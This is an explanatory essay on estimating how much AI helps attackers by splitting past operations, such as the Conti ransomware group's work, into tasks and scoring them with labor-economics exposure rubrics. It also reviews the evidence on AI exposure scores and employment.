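# Measuring AI uplift to attackers by breaking past operations into tasks

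## What does it mean to measure AI uplift by breaking an attack into tasks?

AI uplift is how much an AI system adds to a person's ability to do something. In AI safety, that is usually something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network, committing fraud or carrying out a biological attack. Governments and AI companies want to measure uplift because models that help attackers more need stronger safeguards.

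One proposal for estimating AI uplift comes from labor economics. Economists who study AI's effect on a job often split the job into tasks and rate how far AI could do or speed up each one. An analyst could treat a past attack the same way by working out who did what, rating each task, and adding up the ratings.

### Uplift is a comparison

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as how much more harm a determined user can do with a frontier model than with resources already available, such as search engines, open documents and ordinary software. A figure for uplift is meaningless without a baseline, which is what the user could do with those resources alone.

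Suppose a small catering firm has to scale recipes from four guests to 180. Caterers with a spreadsheet get 90 recipes in 100 right, an AI model working alone gets 99, and caterers using the AI also get 99. A test of the AI alone would give an impressive score of 99%, but the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, performance with AI divided by performance without it, is only 1.1 because the spreadsheet already works well.

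We could instead count recipes per hour. If the job takes half an hour with the spreadsheet and one minute with the AI, the ratio is 30. Both figures correctly describe the same AI doing the same task. If the whole wedding takes the firm 60 hours, the 29 minutes saved are less than 1% of the work.

This is why Vaccaro and colleagues want experiments to have at least three conditions: people working with their usual tools, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether the person contributed anything or just passed on the model's output. Most benchmarks have only that condition, so they can't measure uplift, however hard the questions are. In biology, for example, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that the leading model scored 43.8% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, while virologists answering within their own specialties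 scored 22.1%. The same paper describes controlled studies that found limited evidence that general-purpose models add much to biological threat capability beyond what the internet already offers. These findings are compatible because the test compared a model with experts, while the studies compared people with and without a model.

The ratio is hard to interpret when the success rate without AI is zero or very small. If a user could not do the task at all before, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. Going from one success in 1,000 tries to one in 100 is a tenfold uplift, and so is going from 5% to 50%, but the second change adds fifty times as many successes. It's safer to report the difference in success rates alongside the ratio.

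The baseline also depends on who the user is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* says that trained scientists gain little from advice that would help a beginner, but that experts from neighboring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. The baseline depends, too, on which tools attackers are assumed to have already. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) starts from attackers who make little or no use of AI. A company deciding whether to release a new model might reasonably prefer a baseline that includes the older models anyone can already use, which would usually produce a smaller uplift figure. Readers comparing two uplift figures should first check which baseline each one uses.

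### Five quantities with one name

Even with a fixed baseline, people use "uplift" for several different things. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, a Google DeepMind paper, distinguish capability uplift, where AI improves skills so that more people can launch sophisticated attacks, from throughput uplift, where attacks become faster and more numerous. Murray and colleagues, at the risk-research group SaferAI, divide the matter more finely. They model the risk from a given type of attack with four factors, which multiply:

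expected harm per year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Because the factors are multiplied together, changes in them multiply too. Suppose AI triples the number of attempts and raises the chance of success from 10% to 11%, without changing the other factors. Expected harm would then be 3.3 times as high. An experiment that gives each participant a single try at the operation could at best detect the 1.1-fold increase in the chance of success.

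The factors can also move in opposite directions. Imagine 100 experienced caterers who each take on one large wedding a year, and half of the weddings go well. Then 100 beginners enter the trade because of AI. They also cater one wedding each, and ten go well. Successful weddings rise from 50 to 60, while the success rate falls from 50% to 30%. Someone who looked only at the success rate would conclude that AI had made caterers worse. Similarly, an influx of mostly incompetent attackers could lower average skill and still add to total harm.

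The fifth quantity is the cost of an attack, in money or time. It isn't in the formula, but it matters through its effect on the other four. An attacker who saves a week might make another attempt, prepare the first one better, or not spend the time on attacks at all. Rodriguez and colleagues nevertheless put cost at the center of their framework, arguing that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is a collapse in the cost of the stages that used to demand a lot of time, money or expertise.

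Phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up access or money) shows why it is important to consider only the difficult stages. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) looked for a jump in phishing after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which made fluent emails very easy to write. The FBI's complaint center recorded no notable increase from 2022 to 2023. An industry group's count rose gradually until March 2023, then dropped suddenly. The group attributed the drop to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email is probably not the bottleneck, the stage whose difficulty limits the whole operation.

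That inference seems reasonable but weakly supported. As they acknowledge, criminals may simply have been slow to adopt the tools. The counts also cover attacks, not the money lost in each, so they could have missed a rise in damage per successful attack. Figures from 2023 also can't show what much stronger models do now. Still, the example shows that the cost of one task can fall by a very large amount while the number of attempts stays roughly the same.

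### Reconstruct, score, combine

The task-based method has three steps, and each depends on an assumption that could fail without the others failing.

The analyst first breaks a documented attack into a list of tasks and roles. A task is a unit of work with its own output, small enough to judge whether AI could do it or speed it up. A role is the set of tasks done by one person or one kind of specialist. A similar list for a wedding might run from agreeing on the menu to washing up, with a name and the hours worked beside each task.

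Security researchers already have standard ways of laying out an operation, though these differ somewhat from breaking it into tasks. An attack chain describes an attack as a sequence of stages from preparation to final effect. The best-known version for computer intrusions comes from Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, who adapted it at Lockheed Martin from American military doctrine. Its seven stages begin with research on the target and end with the intruders carrying out their goal. The word "chain" reflects the idea that a failure at any stage stops the attack.

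MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' behavior that the American non-profit MITRE started in 2013, is more detailed and has no fixed order. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines ATT&CK's tactics as the "why" of an action and its techniques as the "how". The October version described in MITRE's *Updates* (2026) has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for organizations' computer systems. These frameworks provide a vocabulary for what attackers do, but an analyst has to find headcounts and hours elsewhere.

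Anyone who reconstructs an attack this way assumes that the surviving evidence covers most of the work and that the next attack will need similar work. Hutchins and colleagues write that most detected intrusions provide a limited set of facts about a single stage, so analysts have to piece together the rest. Planning, recruitment and abandoned attempts probably leave even fewer traces. The next attack may also need different work, because a task list from an operation without AI describes how people divided the work without it. Attackers who have AI might skip some of those tasks, just as a caterer who has AI might stop writing preparation sheets.

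Analysts also have to choose how finely to divide an attack. Murray and colleagues point out that narrow steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark, but that experts judging a broad step can draw on everything they know about how it tends to turn out. When given several narrow steps instead, experts may each picture a different way of carrying them out, and the combined estimate may then not describe any attack that could actually happen.

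The next step is to score each task. Economists have developed rubrics for rating a task's exposure to AI. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) explains that a task is exposed if a worker could do it much faster, at comparable quality, with help from an AI system. This approach relies on a rater being able to tell from a short description how well AI would do the actual task. *Who Counts as Exposed?* warns that ratings of what AI could do in principle may overstate present exposure when they rest on a model's judgment and aren't tied to evidence about current systems or working conditions. Attackers work under more unusual conditions than office workers do, because the AI may refuse to help and a mistake may end the operation.

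A less obvious problem is that this kind of exposure measures speed at equal quality. It can help estimate how much time a competent attacker would save, but it is much less useful for judging whether AI would let someone incompetent do the task at all, which is what worries many people most. To measure that, an analyst would have to change the rubric, for example by rating each task separately for a beginner and a specialist.

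The analyst then combines the scores, which requires an assumption about how the tasks depend on one another. A plain average treats them as interchangeable. If the scores are percentages of time saved, an average weighted by hours correctly gives the share of total labor saved, but it can be a very poor guide to whether the operation succeeds.

Suppose a project succeeds only if all four of its tasks do. Three tasks each have a 90% chance of success, and the fourth has a 10% chance. If the outcomes are independent, the project succeeds 7.3% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1). An AI that makes the three easy tasks certain but doesn't help with the hard one raises that to 10%. An AI that only raises the hard task's chance from 10% to 20% doubles the original rate to 14.6%. Ranking the two AIs by the number of tasks they improve would put the first ahead, even though the second helps the project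 more.

Multiplying the chances avoids that error, but it assumes that the analyst knows the chances, that every task is necessary, and that failure at one task doesn't change the odds at the next. The simple version of the arithmetic doesn't hold if an attacker can retry a failed stage.

### Why anyone wants to do it this way

Measuring AI's effect on whole attacks directly would be better, because breaking them into tasks requires so many assumptions, but the most harmful kinds of attack are rare. Murray and colleagues note that very little data links actual harm to the use of AI, and that for biological weapons, the absence of recent attacks provides little more than an upper bound on the risk.

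Researchers also can't stage a real attack. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend harmless substitute tasks, but acknowledge that performance on a substitute doesn't always predict performance on the task of concern. Trials with human participants can take months to plan, run and analyze, and new models come out faster than that. A task list is appealing because an analyst can score it again when the next model comes out.

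The other reason is coverage, since a large operation needs many kinds of work and any one test captures only a few of them. Rodriguez and colleagues found that existing cyber evaluations focused mostly on exploiting vulnerabilities and often neglected other phases, including some where AI showed significant potential. Tests can have gaps even when they are designed to be broad. Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask an AI assistant and matched them to twelve ATT&CK tactics, but three of the tactics had no questions. A full list of tasks at least makes such gaps visible, and it includes the dull parts of an operation that nobody builds benchmarks for, such as buying equipment or managing people.

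### How much of this exists

As of December 2026, no public study appears to have scored the reconstructed task list of a real attack with a rubric from labor economics. Companies or governments may have done so privately.

Published work covers each step separately, and some of it comes close to combining them. The nearest is probably *Modelling large scale cyber attacks from advanced AI systems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that estimates how many human hours the stages of a sophisticated espionage operation would require, using the SolarWinds hack of American government networks as an example. It examines what kind of AI system could carry out such an attack, rather than how much AI would help the people who carried it out. Rodriguez and colleagues asked experts for the relative cost of each phase in historical cases and looked for bottlenecks, but they tested a model on security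 challenges rather than rating tasks with a rubric.

Other studies work from general attack stages. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) assesses what AI adds at each of seven steps, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), the companion to SaferAI's methodology, gives numerical estimates for nine attack scenarios. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) sorts a year of real AI-assisted attacks that Anthropic observed by ATT&CK category. This is closer to observed exposure, a measure of what people actually use AI for. It has no baseline, so it doesn't show whether the same attackers would have managed without the AI.

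Comparisons that have a baseline come from trials. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* gave half its participants AI tools and found limited evidence that the tools helped people complete an entire operation. None of these works starts, as a labor economist would, by listing the people in a real attack and the jobs each of them did.

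## How do economists score a job's exposure to AI, and do the scores predict anything?

In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane split jobs into tasks to explain how computers affected work. Computers replaced people at routine tasks and helped them with non-routine mental work. One job can contain both kinds of task, so asking which parts of bookkeeping a computer can do is more useful than asking whether it will replace bookkeepers.

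This approach requires a list of the tasks in each job. American researchers usually take theirs from O\*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Version 30.2 has 923 occupations and, as *Who Counts as Exposed?* reports, 18,796 pairs of an occupation and a task. Each task is a short description, such as "cash checks and process credit card advances for patrons" for casino cashiers. The database also includes workers' survey answers about how often they do each task and their working conditions.

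Scoring tasks instead of whole jobs can greatly change the estimate of how many jobs are at risk. In a paper first circulated in 2013, Frey and Osborne of Oxford University had experts label the O\*NET occupations they felt sure about as automatable or not, then used a statistical model to extend the labels to the rest. They estimated that 47% of American jobs were at high risk of automation, meaning a probability above 70%. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn replied in 2017 that people with the same job title do different work. Using a survey in which workers reported their own tasks, they found that 38% of American jobs were high-risk if everyone in an occupation was given the same risk, but only 9% were if the risk varied with each worker's tasks. The figure fell because many workers in high-risk occupations also did tasks that machines did badly, which brought them below the cut-off.

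### The rubric behind most exposure scores

The most widely used scores for current AI come from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. They call a task exposed if a large language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT), or software built on one, would cut the time a person needs for it by at least half at equal quality. Quality counts as equal if whoever receives the work wouldn't notice or care that AI had helped. Raters give each task one of these labels:

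- **E0, no exposure.** The model can't halve the time at equal quality. Tasks that need a lot of in-person interaction also go here.
- **E1, direct exposure.** The model alone, through an ordinary chat window, can halve the time. Typical examples are drafting, translating, and summarizing documents of medium length.
- **E2, exposure through added software.** The model alone can't halve the time, but someone could build software on top of it that would, such as a tool that searches a company's records.

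A further label, E3, covers tasks that need the AI to read or create images. Eloundou and colleagues merge it with E2 in all their analyses. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise, so the labels leave out what AI could do for a beginner. Raters also had to imagine a model that could take in about 2,000 words and had no information from the past year, which fits the models of early 2023 but not the AI agents of 2026. Eloundou and colleagues call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary. They chose a high one partly because they guessed that real savings would fall short of raters' estimates.

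The researchers labeled the activities that clearly needed physical work. Contractors who had experience reviewing OpenAI's models labeled the rest, and GPT-4 separately labeled every task. The contractors knew the models well but often didn't know the occupations. They often couldn't see which occupation they were rating, because they worked from broader "detailed work activities" that several occupations share. For example, O\*NET lists the casino cashier's task under "execute sales or other financial transactions", along with an online merchant's task of emailing order confirmations, although a language model can help the merchant much more.

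Eloundou and colleagues then turn the labels into three scores for each occupation. Suppose the office manager of a catering firm has ten tasks that take equal time. Three are E1, such as writing quotes and translating menus. Four are E2, such as checking current supplier prices and answering customers from the firm's booking records. The other three, such as showing new staff how to lay a table, are E0.

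- Counting only E1 gives 3 ÷ 10 = 0.3, the lower bound.
- Counting E1 plus half of E2 gives (3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5.
- Counting E1 plus all of E2 gives (3 + 4) ÷ 10 = 0.7, the upper bound.

Economists most often use the middle score, beta, which gives E2 tasks half weight because the software they need would take extra investment. A task counts as exposed only if AI could at least halve the time it takes, so a 45% saving counts for nothing and full automation counts the same as a 50% saving. A beta of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that AI could do half the job or save half the time. If the office manager works 40 hours, the three E1 tasks take 12 of them, and AI would save at least six. The E2 tasks take 16 hours, and AI would save at least eight of those if somebody built the software and the firm installed it.

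On the human ratings, the average occupation scored 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46 on the three measures. The choice of measure greatly affects how many workers count as exposed. *Who Counts as Exposed?* applied different weights to GPT-4's original labels and counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no credit for E2, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. No data can settle which weight is right, because that depends on how much a speed-up should count before anyone has built the software for it. The right weight might also differ between attackers, since a well-funded group could build its own tools, while a beginner would have to wait for someone else to release them.

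GPT-4 and the human raters agreed on E1 for 80.8% of tasks, but both gave that label to only about 15% of tasks, so two raters assigning it at random at that rate would agree about 75% of the time. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.22. Agreement was much better on whether a task was exposed at all, by either route, at 82.1% where chance would give about 50%, with a correlation of 0.65. So the raters could roughly agree on where AI might help somehow, but not on where a chat window would be enough, which is a problem for anyone who wants to know what an unskilled person could do with only a chatbot.

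### How much each task counts

Real tasks don't take equal time. Suppose the office manager spends four hours a week on the E1 tasks, 12 on the E2 tasks and 24 on the E0 tasks. Weighting by hours cuts all three scores by far more than a rounding error:

| Score | Ten equal tasks | Weighted by hours |
|---|---|---|
| E1 only | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| E1 + half of E2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| E1 + all of E2 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

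Researchers weight tasks in several ways. Eloundou and colleagues usually give O\*NET's "core" tasks twice the weight of its "supplemental" ones. Others use workers' ratings of each task's importance, estimate the hours spent on each task from how often workers say they do it, or have a language model guess the hours. In *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026), Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi object that the core/supplemental split is too coarse and that a model's guesses add another layer of opaque judgment.

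Task weights can matter a lot for a single job. Eloundou and colleagues mention that barbers score as reasonably exposed when the scoring ignores how important each task is, presumably because cutting hair counts no more than paperwork. Weights seem to matter much less across the whole economy. Eloundou and colleagues found no significant change when they used O\*NET's importance ratings, and Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, got nearly identical scores from simple, importance-weighted and frequency-weighted averages. Errors in individual jobs probably cancel out over hundreds of occupations, but when an analyst scores one operation, there are no other scores to offset an error.

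Missing tasks may distort scores more than bad weights do. *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) scored British jobs using a survey that asks workers about up to 44 activities, which cover only about a third of working hours. The researchers then measured how often a randomly chosen person who reported using AI at work outscored a randomly chosen person who didn't. Chance would give 50%. The rate was 72% when they assumed that the unseen hours resembled the seen ones, 66% when they assumed that AI couldn't help with any of the unseen hours, and 52% when they assumed that it could help with all of them. Anyone reconstructing an attack from partial evidence has to make the same kind of assumption, usually without a survey to test it on.

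### Patents, abilities and actual use

Some economists avoid rating tasks by hand. Webb (2020) compared the wording of AI patents with the wording of task descriptions, so a job scores high if inventors have been patenting AI for similar work. Felten, Raj and Seamans linked progress in AI to the human abilities that O\*NET lists for each occupation. Their scores for 774 occupations are on a scale with an average of zero, according to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), which compares seven exposure measures. A score on that scale shows where a job stands relative to other jobs, not a share of tasks, so it would be of little use for a single operation with nothing to rank it against.

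Observed exposure starts from what people use AI for. Massenkoff and McCrory (2026) built the main version at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They matched anonymized Claude conversations to O\*NET tasks and counted a task as covered only if it had at least 100 instances of work-related use and Eloundou and colleagues had rated it E1 or E2. A covered task gets between half and full credit, rising with the share of use that is automated, meaning that Claude does the task instead of helping a person do it. For instance, if 60% of the use is automated, the task gets 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. Finally, they averaged the task scores in each occupation, weighted by time.

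The results fall far below the theoretical scores. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could in theory speed up 94% of the work, but Claude covered only 33%. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers had none. Some of the gap comes from law, habit or missing software. For example, Eloundou and colleagues rated authorizing drug refills as fully exposed, and Anthropic agrees that a language model could speed up this task, but Anthropic hadn't seen anyone use Claude for it. Some people will also have used other companies' models, and Anthropic can't see that use.

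About 97% of the observed use fell on tasks that the 2023 ratings had marked as feasible. GPT-4 had put roughly 55% of all tasks in that group, so the ratings predicted much better than chance where people would use AI. This doesn't show that AI halved the time those tasks take, since people may use it where it saves very little. The finished measure of observed exposure also can't independently test the 2023 ratings. *Who Counts as Exposed?* points out that a task rated E0 in 2023 gets zero observed exposure no matter how many people use Claude for it.

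### Raters agree on the order but not the amount

Henseke and colleagues ran the most thorough test of how much the choice of rater matters. They gave nine AI models from three companies the same 1,100 pairs of a task and an occupation group, with the same rubric and importance weights. The models mostly agreed on the ranking, with correlations between any two models' rankings of 0.74 to 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. But the share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% with one model to 38% with another.

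Running the same model again changed the ranking very little, but switching to another version from the same company could change it as much as switching companies. Like the choice of rater, the threshold for counting a task as exposed affected the scores much more than the order of the jobs. Henseke and colleagues normally counted a task as exposed if AI could save a quarter of the time. When they raised this to a half, the share of jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 29% to 4%, while the order stayed almost the same.

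The raters disagree about how much AI would help, which is a problem for anyone who wants to score a single attack, because they need that amount for one particular operation. An economist who compares hundreds of occupations can often work with the ranking alone, as Henseke and colleagues do.

Seven leading measures of exposure agree least about the most exposed occupations, according to a comparison by Gimbel and colleagues cited in *Measuring AI's Economic Reach* (Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga, 2026). Individual labels can also be unstable. When Mouchel and colleagues changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are, more than 20% of the labels changed. The figure fell below 1.6% when they gave the models news reports, research abstracts and facts about each workplace. But consistent labels can still be wrong. Henseke and colleagues acknowledge that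 if all nine of their models share a bias, perhaps because they trained on the same commentary about AI and jobs, averaging their ratings won't remove or reveal it.

Part of the disagreement comes from combining several questions into one number. Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga separately rate how much reasoning a task needs, how much physical work it involves, and whether laws or professional rules restrict the use of AI. They estimate that these restrictions block AI from an additional 19.6% of American labor time, weighted by its economic value. Criminals would ignore most of these restrictions, so a score that includes them would probably understate what AI could do for an attacker.

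Dominski and colleagues had one AI model split each O\*NET task into about five subtasks. Three models then judged how much time AI could save, how much of the task it could complete without a person, and on how much of it people keep an advantage. The task's score is the average of the first two figures and the share on which people have no advantage. If those are 60%, 40% and 50%, the task scores 50 out of 100. How much AI could complete without a person is closer to what matters for an unskilled attacker than the time-halving test.

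They rated the same tasks for successive generations of AI, which shows how quickly scores go out of date. Average exposure rose from 27 for the first chatbots to 45 for the AI agents of 2026, and the share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% to 41%.

### Scores track who uses AI

The best evidence for exposure scores is that people in high-scoring jobs use AI more. Dominski and colleagues compared several scores with a survey that asked a representative sample of American workers, between August 2025 and May 2026, whether they used generative AI at work. Across the 141 occupations with enough answers, the share of workers who used it ranged from 5% to 87%. Reported use had a correlation of 0.73 with the upper-bound score from Eloundou and colleagues (E1 plus all of E2) and 0.70 with the ability-based score from Felten and colleagues.

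A correlation of 0.73 means the score accounts for a little over half of the variation between occupations. That is impressive for ratings made in 2023, before most of this adoption happened. Surprisingly, newer ratings weren't clearly better. Dominski and colleagues' score for the AI agents of 2026 had a correlation of only 0.57, although the increase in that score since before generative AI had a correlation of 0.71. Workers' use of AI may depend more on how well their jobs suited early chatbots than on what the latest systems can do.

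Henseke and colleagues found a similar pattern among individual British workers. Between late 2023 and the first half of 2024, predicted AI use rose from 31% to 47% in the most exposed fifth of jobs, and stayed below 10% in the least exposed fifth. Their score had no clear relationship with the use of automated machinery, as one would hope of a score for language models, but it did predict the use of other office software. About a third of the score's link with AI use disappeared once they controlled for that software use, so exposure scores partly measure whether someone works at a computer.

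Records of actual use may do worse than ratings of what AI could do. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, compared measures built from AI companies' usage data with the same survey of American workers and found no correlation above 0.41. The comparison with Dominski and colleagues' 0.73 isn't exact, because the two teams grouped occupations differently and some of the usage measures depend on how many people work in each occupation. But a company's logs cover only its own customers. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of American employment but accounted for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through its business channel.

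### The evidence on employment is much weaker

Yin and Ogut then tested how much this skew matters when economists use the scores to study jobs. They used 13.1 million records of American workers from a yearly census survey, covering 2015 to 2024, to estimate how employment changed after 2022 in more exposed occupations. They made this estimate with ten exposure measures that differed only in their platform data, which came from Claude at different dates and through different channels, and from Microsoft's Copilot. All ten estimates showed lower employment in more exposed occupations, but the largest was 1.9 times the smallest.

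Some of that spread might come from coverage, because five of the ten measures matched only about two-thirds of the sample. Comparing the earliest and latest releases of consumer data from Claude, with the same surveyed workers and years, avoids this problem. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest release and 0.22 points using the latest.

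In a separate comparison, Yin and Ogut swapped Claude's consumer data for data from its business channel, and the estimated effect on employment changed from negative to positive. The positive estimates weren't statistically significant, so they don't show that AI created jobs, but the change in sign shows how little a researcher could conclude from one company's data. Yin and Ogut also reweighted the measures to match the American workforce. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers then replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries at the top of the ranking. The estimated effect shrank by 93% for a measure based on Claude data and by 42% for one based on Copilot data.

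Other employment results are similarly fragile. Anthropic found that for every ten percentage points of observed exposure, the US government's forecast of job growth to 2034 was 0.6 points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. But the link is with a forecast rather than actual job growth, and Yin and Ogut found that reweighting to the workforce shrank it by 45%. Anthropic found no clear rise in actual unemployment among the most exposed workers.

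Dominski and colleagues, using later data that run to mid-2026, found no significant change in total employment in the occupations whose exposure had risen most. But the number of workers under 30 in those occupations fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of the rise in exposure (roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job). Unemployment didn't rise among young people who had worked in these occupations, so employers were probably hiring fewer of them rather than laying them off. The same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern, which makes AI a plausible cause, although they don't claim to have shown this.

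Exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways besides AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) uses the scores from Eloundou and colleagues to argue that exposed jobs were getting worse before ChatGPT came out, which would mean that something else started the decline. Remote work is one possible cause. Henseke and colleagues found fewer new British job postings in exposed occupations after 2022, whichever of their nine raters' scores they used. When they adjusted for how easily people in each occupation can work from home, the scores from seven of the nine raters showed a significant increase instead.

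### Exposure was never a forecast of job loss

Defenders of exposure scores reasonably answer much of this criticism by saying the scores were never meant to predict who would lose their job. Eloundou and colleagues write that they don't distinguish between AI that helps workers and AI that replaces them, and they don't predict how fast anyone will adopt it. In his newsletter essay *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Alex Imas complains that people who hear a job is "80% exposed" picture 80% of it disappearing. He compares a management consultant, who has many exposed tasks, with a truck driver, who has few. AI might make the consultant more valuable by freeing up time for clients. The driver could be in more danger, because a company that automates driving has automated almost the whole job.

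Employment also depends on demand, which task ratings don't measure. If each worker can make ten times as many calculators and customers don't want any more of them, the firm needs a tenth of the workers, but it may hire if lower prices bring in enough new customers. *AI and jobs*, a review of the field by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), makes the related criticism that exposure measures assess whether automation is feasible and ignore the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how quickly it happens.

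Being able to move a job abroad turned out to be very different from doing it. Anthropic cites an earlier attempt to measure which jobs companies could move, which identified about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable. A decade later, most of those jobs still had healthy employment growth.

The defense seems right about what the scores mean. A measure of where AI could help doesn't fail just because employment held up, and it passes a reasonable test if people in high-scoring jobs use AI more. But that meaning limits how the scores can be used. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) notes that Eloundou and colleagues stated the limits of their method clearly, but that other people who use the scores don't always mention them. The same could easily happen with scores for attacks. A high score would mean that AI could speed up much of the work, but it wouldn't show that more people would attempt the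 attack or that more of them would succeed.

### What economists can check their scores against

Economists could find most of these problems only because they had something to compare the scores with. O\*NET gives every research team the same list of tasks, so when two teams disagree about a job, they can look up which tasks they rated differently. Researchers who study attacks have no such shared list. Two analysts who reconstruct the same operation could list different tasks and make different guesses about the hours, even if both use the vocabulary of MITRE ATT&CK.

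Economists can ask ordinary workers, including those who don't use AI, what they do at work and whether they use it, but nobody can survey a representative sample of attackers. Investigators learn mostly about attackers who get caught, and AI companies see only those who use their models and are detected.

Economists also have data on outcomes. The US government's monthly labor survey covers about 60,000 households and goes back long before generative AI, so Dominski and colleagues could check whether exposed jobs were already losing young workers before it arrived. There is no comparable record of attacks that includes failed attempts.

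## What do past cases show about who did what in an attack?

O\*NET has no entry for attackers, so an analyst has to work out who did what from the evidence each attack left, which varies greatly. Leaked messages from Conti, a criminal group, include part of its payroll. For the SolarWinds hack of American government networks, the best-known headcount is a guess by a company that helped investigate it. The records on Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and on terrorist bomb plots have little detail about labor, but they include failures.

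### Conti had a payroll and a personnel department

The Conti group extorted money between 2020 and 2022 using ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its attack on Ireland's health service in May 2021 forced clinics to cancel appointments, and full recovery took four months. Krebs on Security (2022), a blog by the journalist Brian Krebs, puts the cost at more than $600 million. In February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine and Conti declared its support for Russia, someone leaked nearly two years of the group's internal chats.

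In *Money Over Morals*, Gray, Cable and colleagues (2023) used the chats to study Conti as a business. They read 168,624 messages sent under 463 aliases and tried to work out the roles of the 50 best-connected aliases. The work fell into four areas: management, software and infrastructure, breaking into networks, and negotiating with victims. Recruiters advertised on ordinary job sites. Some of the people they hired didn't know what their employer did, and asked why they were paid in cryptocurrency and why nobody would tell them the company's name.

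Other researchers found a similar structure. *Inside the leak* (Paternoster, Nazzari and colleagues, 2025) compared people's positions in Conti's message network with what they wrote about, and concluded that the group had a hierarchy with specialized roles, much like a legitimate business. *Conti leaks* (Patrick) describes a study by criminologists at Deakin University in Australia that found a chief executive, three senior managers and four middle managers. Six people handled recruitment, six did administrative work such as paying invoices and resetting passwords, and two negotiated with victims.

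The most useful item for a task-based analysis is a message in which one manager lists the size and monthly pay of each team. Gray and colleagues reproduce the headcounts and pay, from which the shares below follow:

| Team | People | Monthly pay | Share of people | Share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main team | 52 | $97,447 | 64% | 67% |
| Reverse engineering (studying how existing software works) | 16 | $23,347 | 20% | 16% |
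| Research | 6 | $12,500 | 7% | 9% |
| Open-source intelligence (research using public information) | 4 | $9,000 | 5% | 6% |
| New team | 3 | $4,000 | 4% | 3% |
| Total | 81 | $146,294 | | |

Few other attackers have left such a precise record of who did what. But almost two-thirds of the people in it are in the "main team", a label that doesn't separate programmers from testers or administrators, and AI might help each of these groups to a very different degree.

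The list also leaves out many of the people who carried out the attacks. Ransomware groups usually rely on affiliates, who break into victims' networks using the group's software and keep part of the ransom. Gray and colleagues found 17 ransom payments that were immediately split in two by an exact percentage. Conti's share ranged from 5% to 40% and was most often 20%, which left 80% for the affiliate. If affiliates' pay even roughly reflects how scarce their skills are, some of Conti's most valuable labor was not on its payroll. Conti also seems to have hired outside contractors to send most of its spam.

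### One leak gives several different headcounts

Estimates of how many people worked for Conti vary widely, even when they come from the same chats. According to Krebs on Security, a manager reported 62 employees on July 18, 2021, and 87 on July 30. The payroll message lists 81. Patrick's figure of about 450 people is roughly the number of accounts that appeared over 20 months, and one person may have used several.

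The lower figures are better evidence of how many people worked for Conti at one time, because they come from managers who knew whom they were paying. But they cover only salaried staff, and probably not all of them. Sources also disagree on pay, with Patrick reporting typical salaries of $10,000 to $20,000 a month and Krebs on Security reporting $1,000 to $2,000 for most employees. The payroll message, which works out to about $1,800 per person, supports the lower range.

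Conti also changed over time. *Multi-Scale Temporal Structure of the Conti Ransomware Communication Network* (Cornell, Roughan and colleagues, 2026) divided the chats into two-week windows, compared who talked to whom, and identified four periods with different patterns. The average correlation between two windows was 0.43 within the same period and 0.09 across different periods. A single organization chart drawn from all 20 months would therefore combine arrangements that never existed at the same time.

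The same study found that the busiest accounts appeared early in each period, while less active ones kept turning up throughout, so a short sample of messages would likely include the managers but miss many other workers. The leaked chats also contain no messages from mid-November 2020 to late January 2021. In October 2021 a manager told everyone to move to a new server, and the leak doesn't include what people wrote there.

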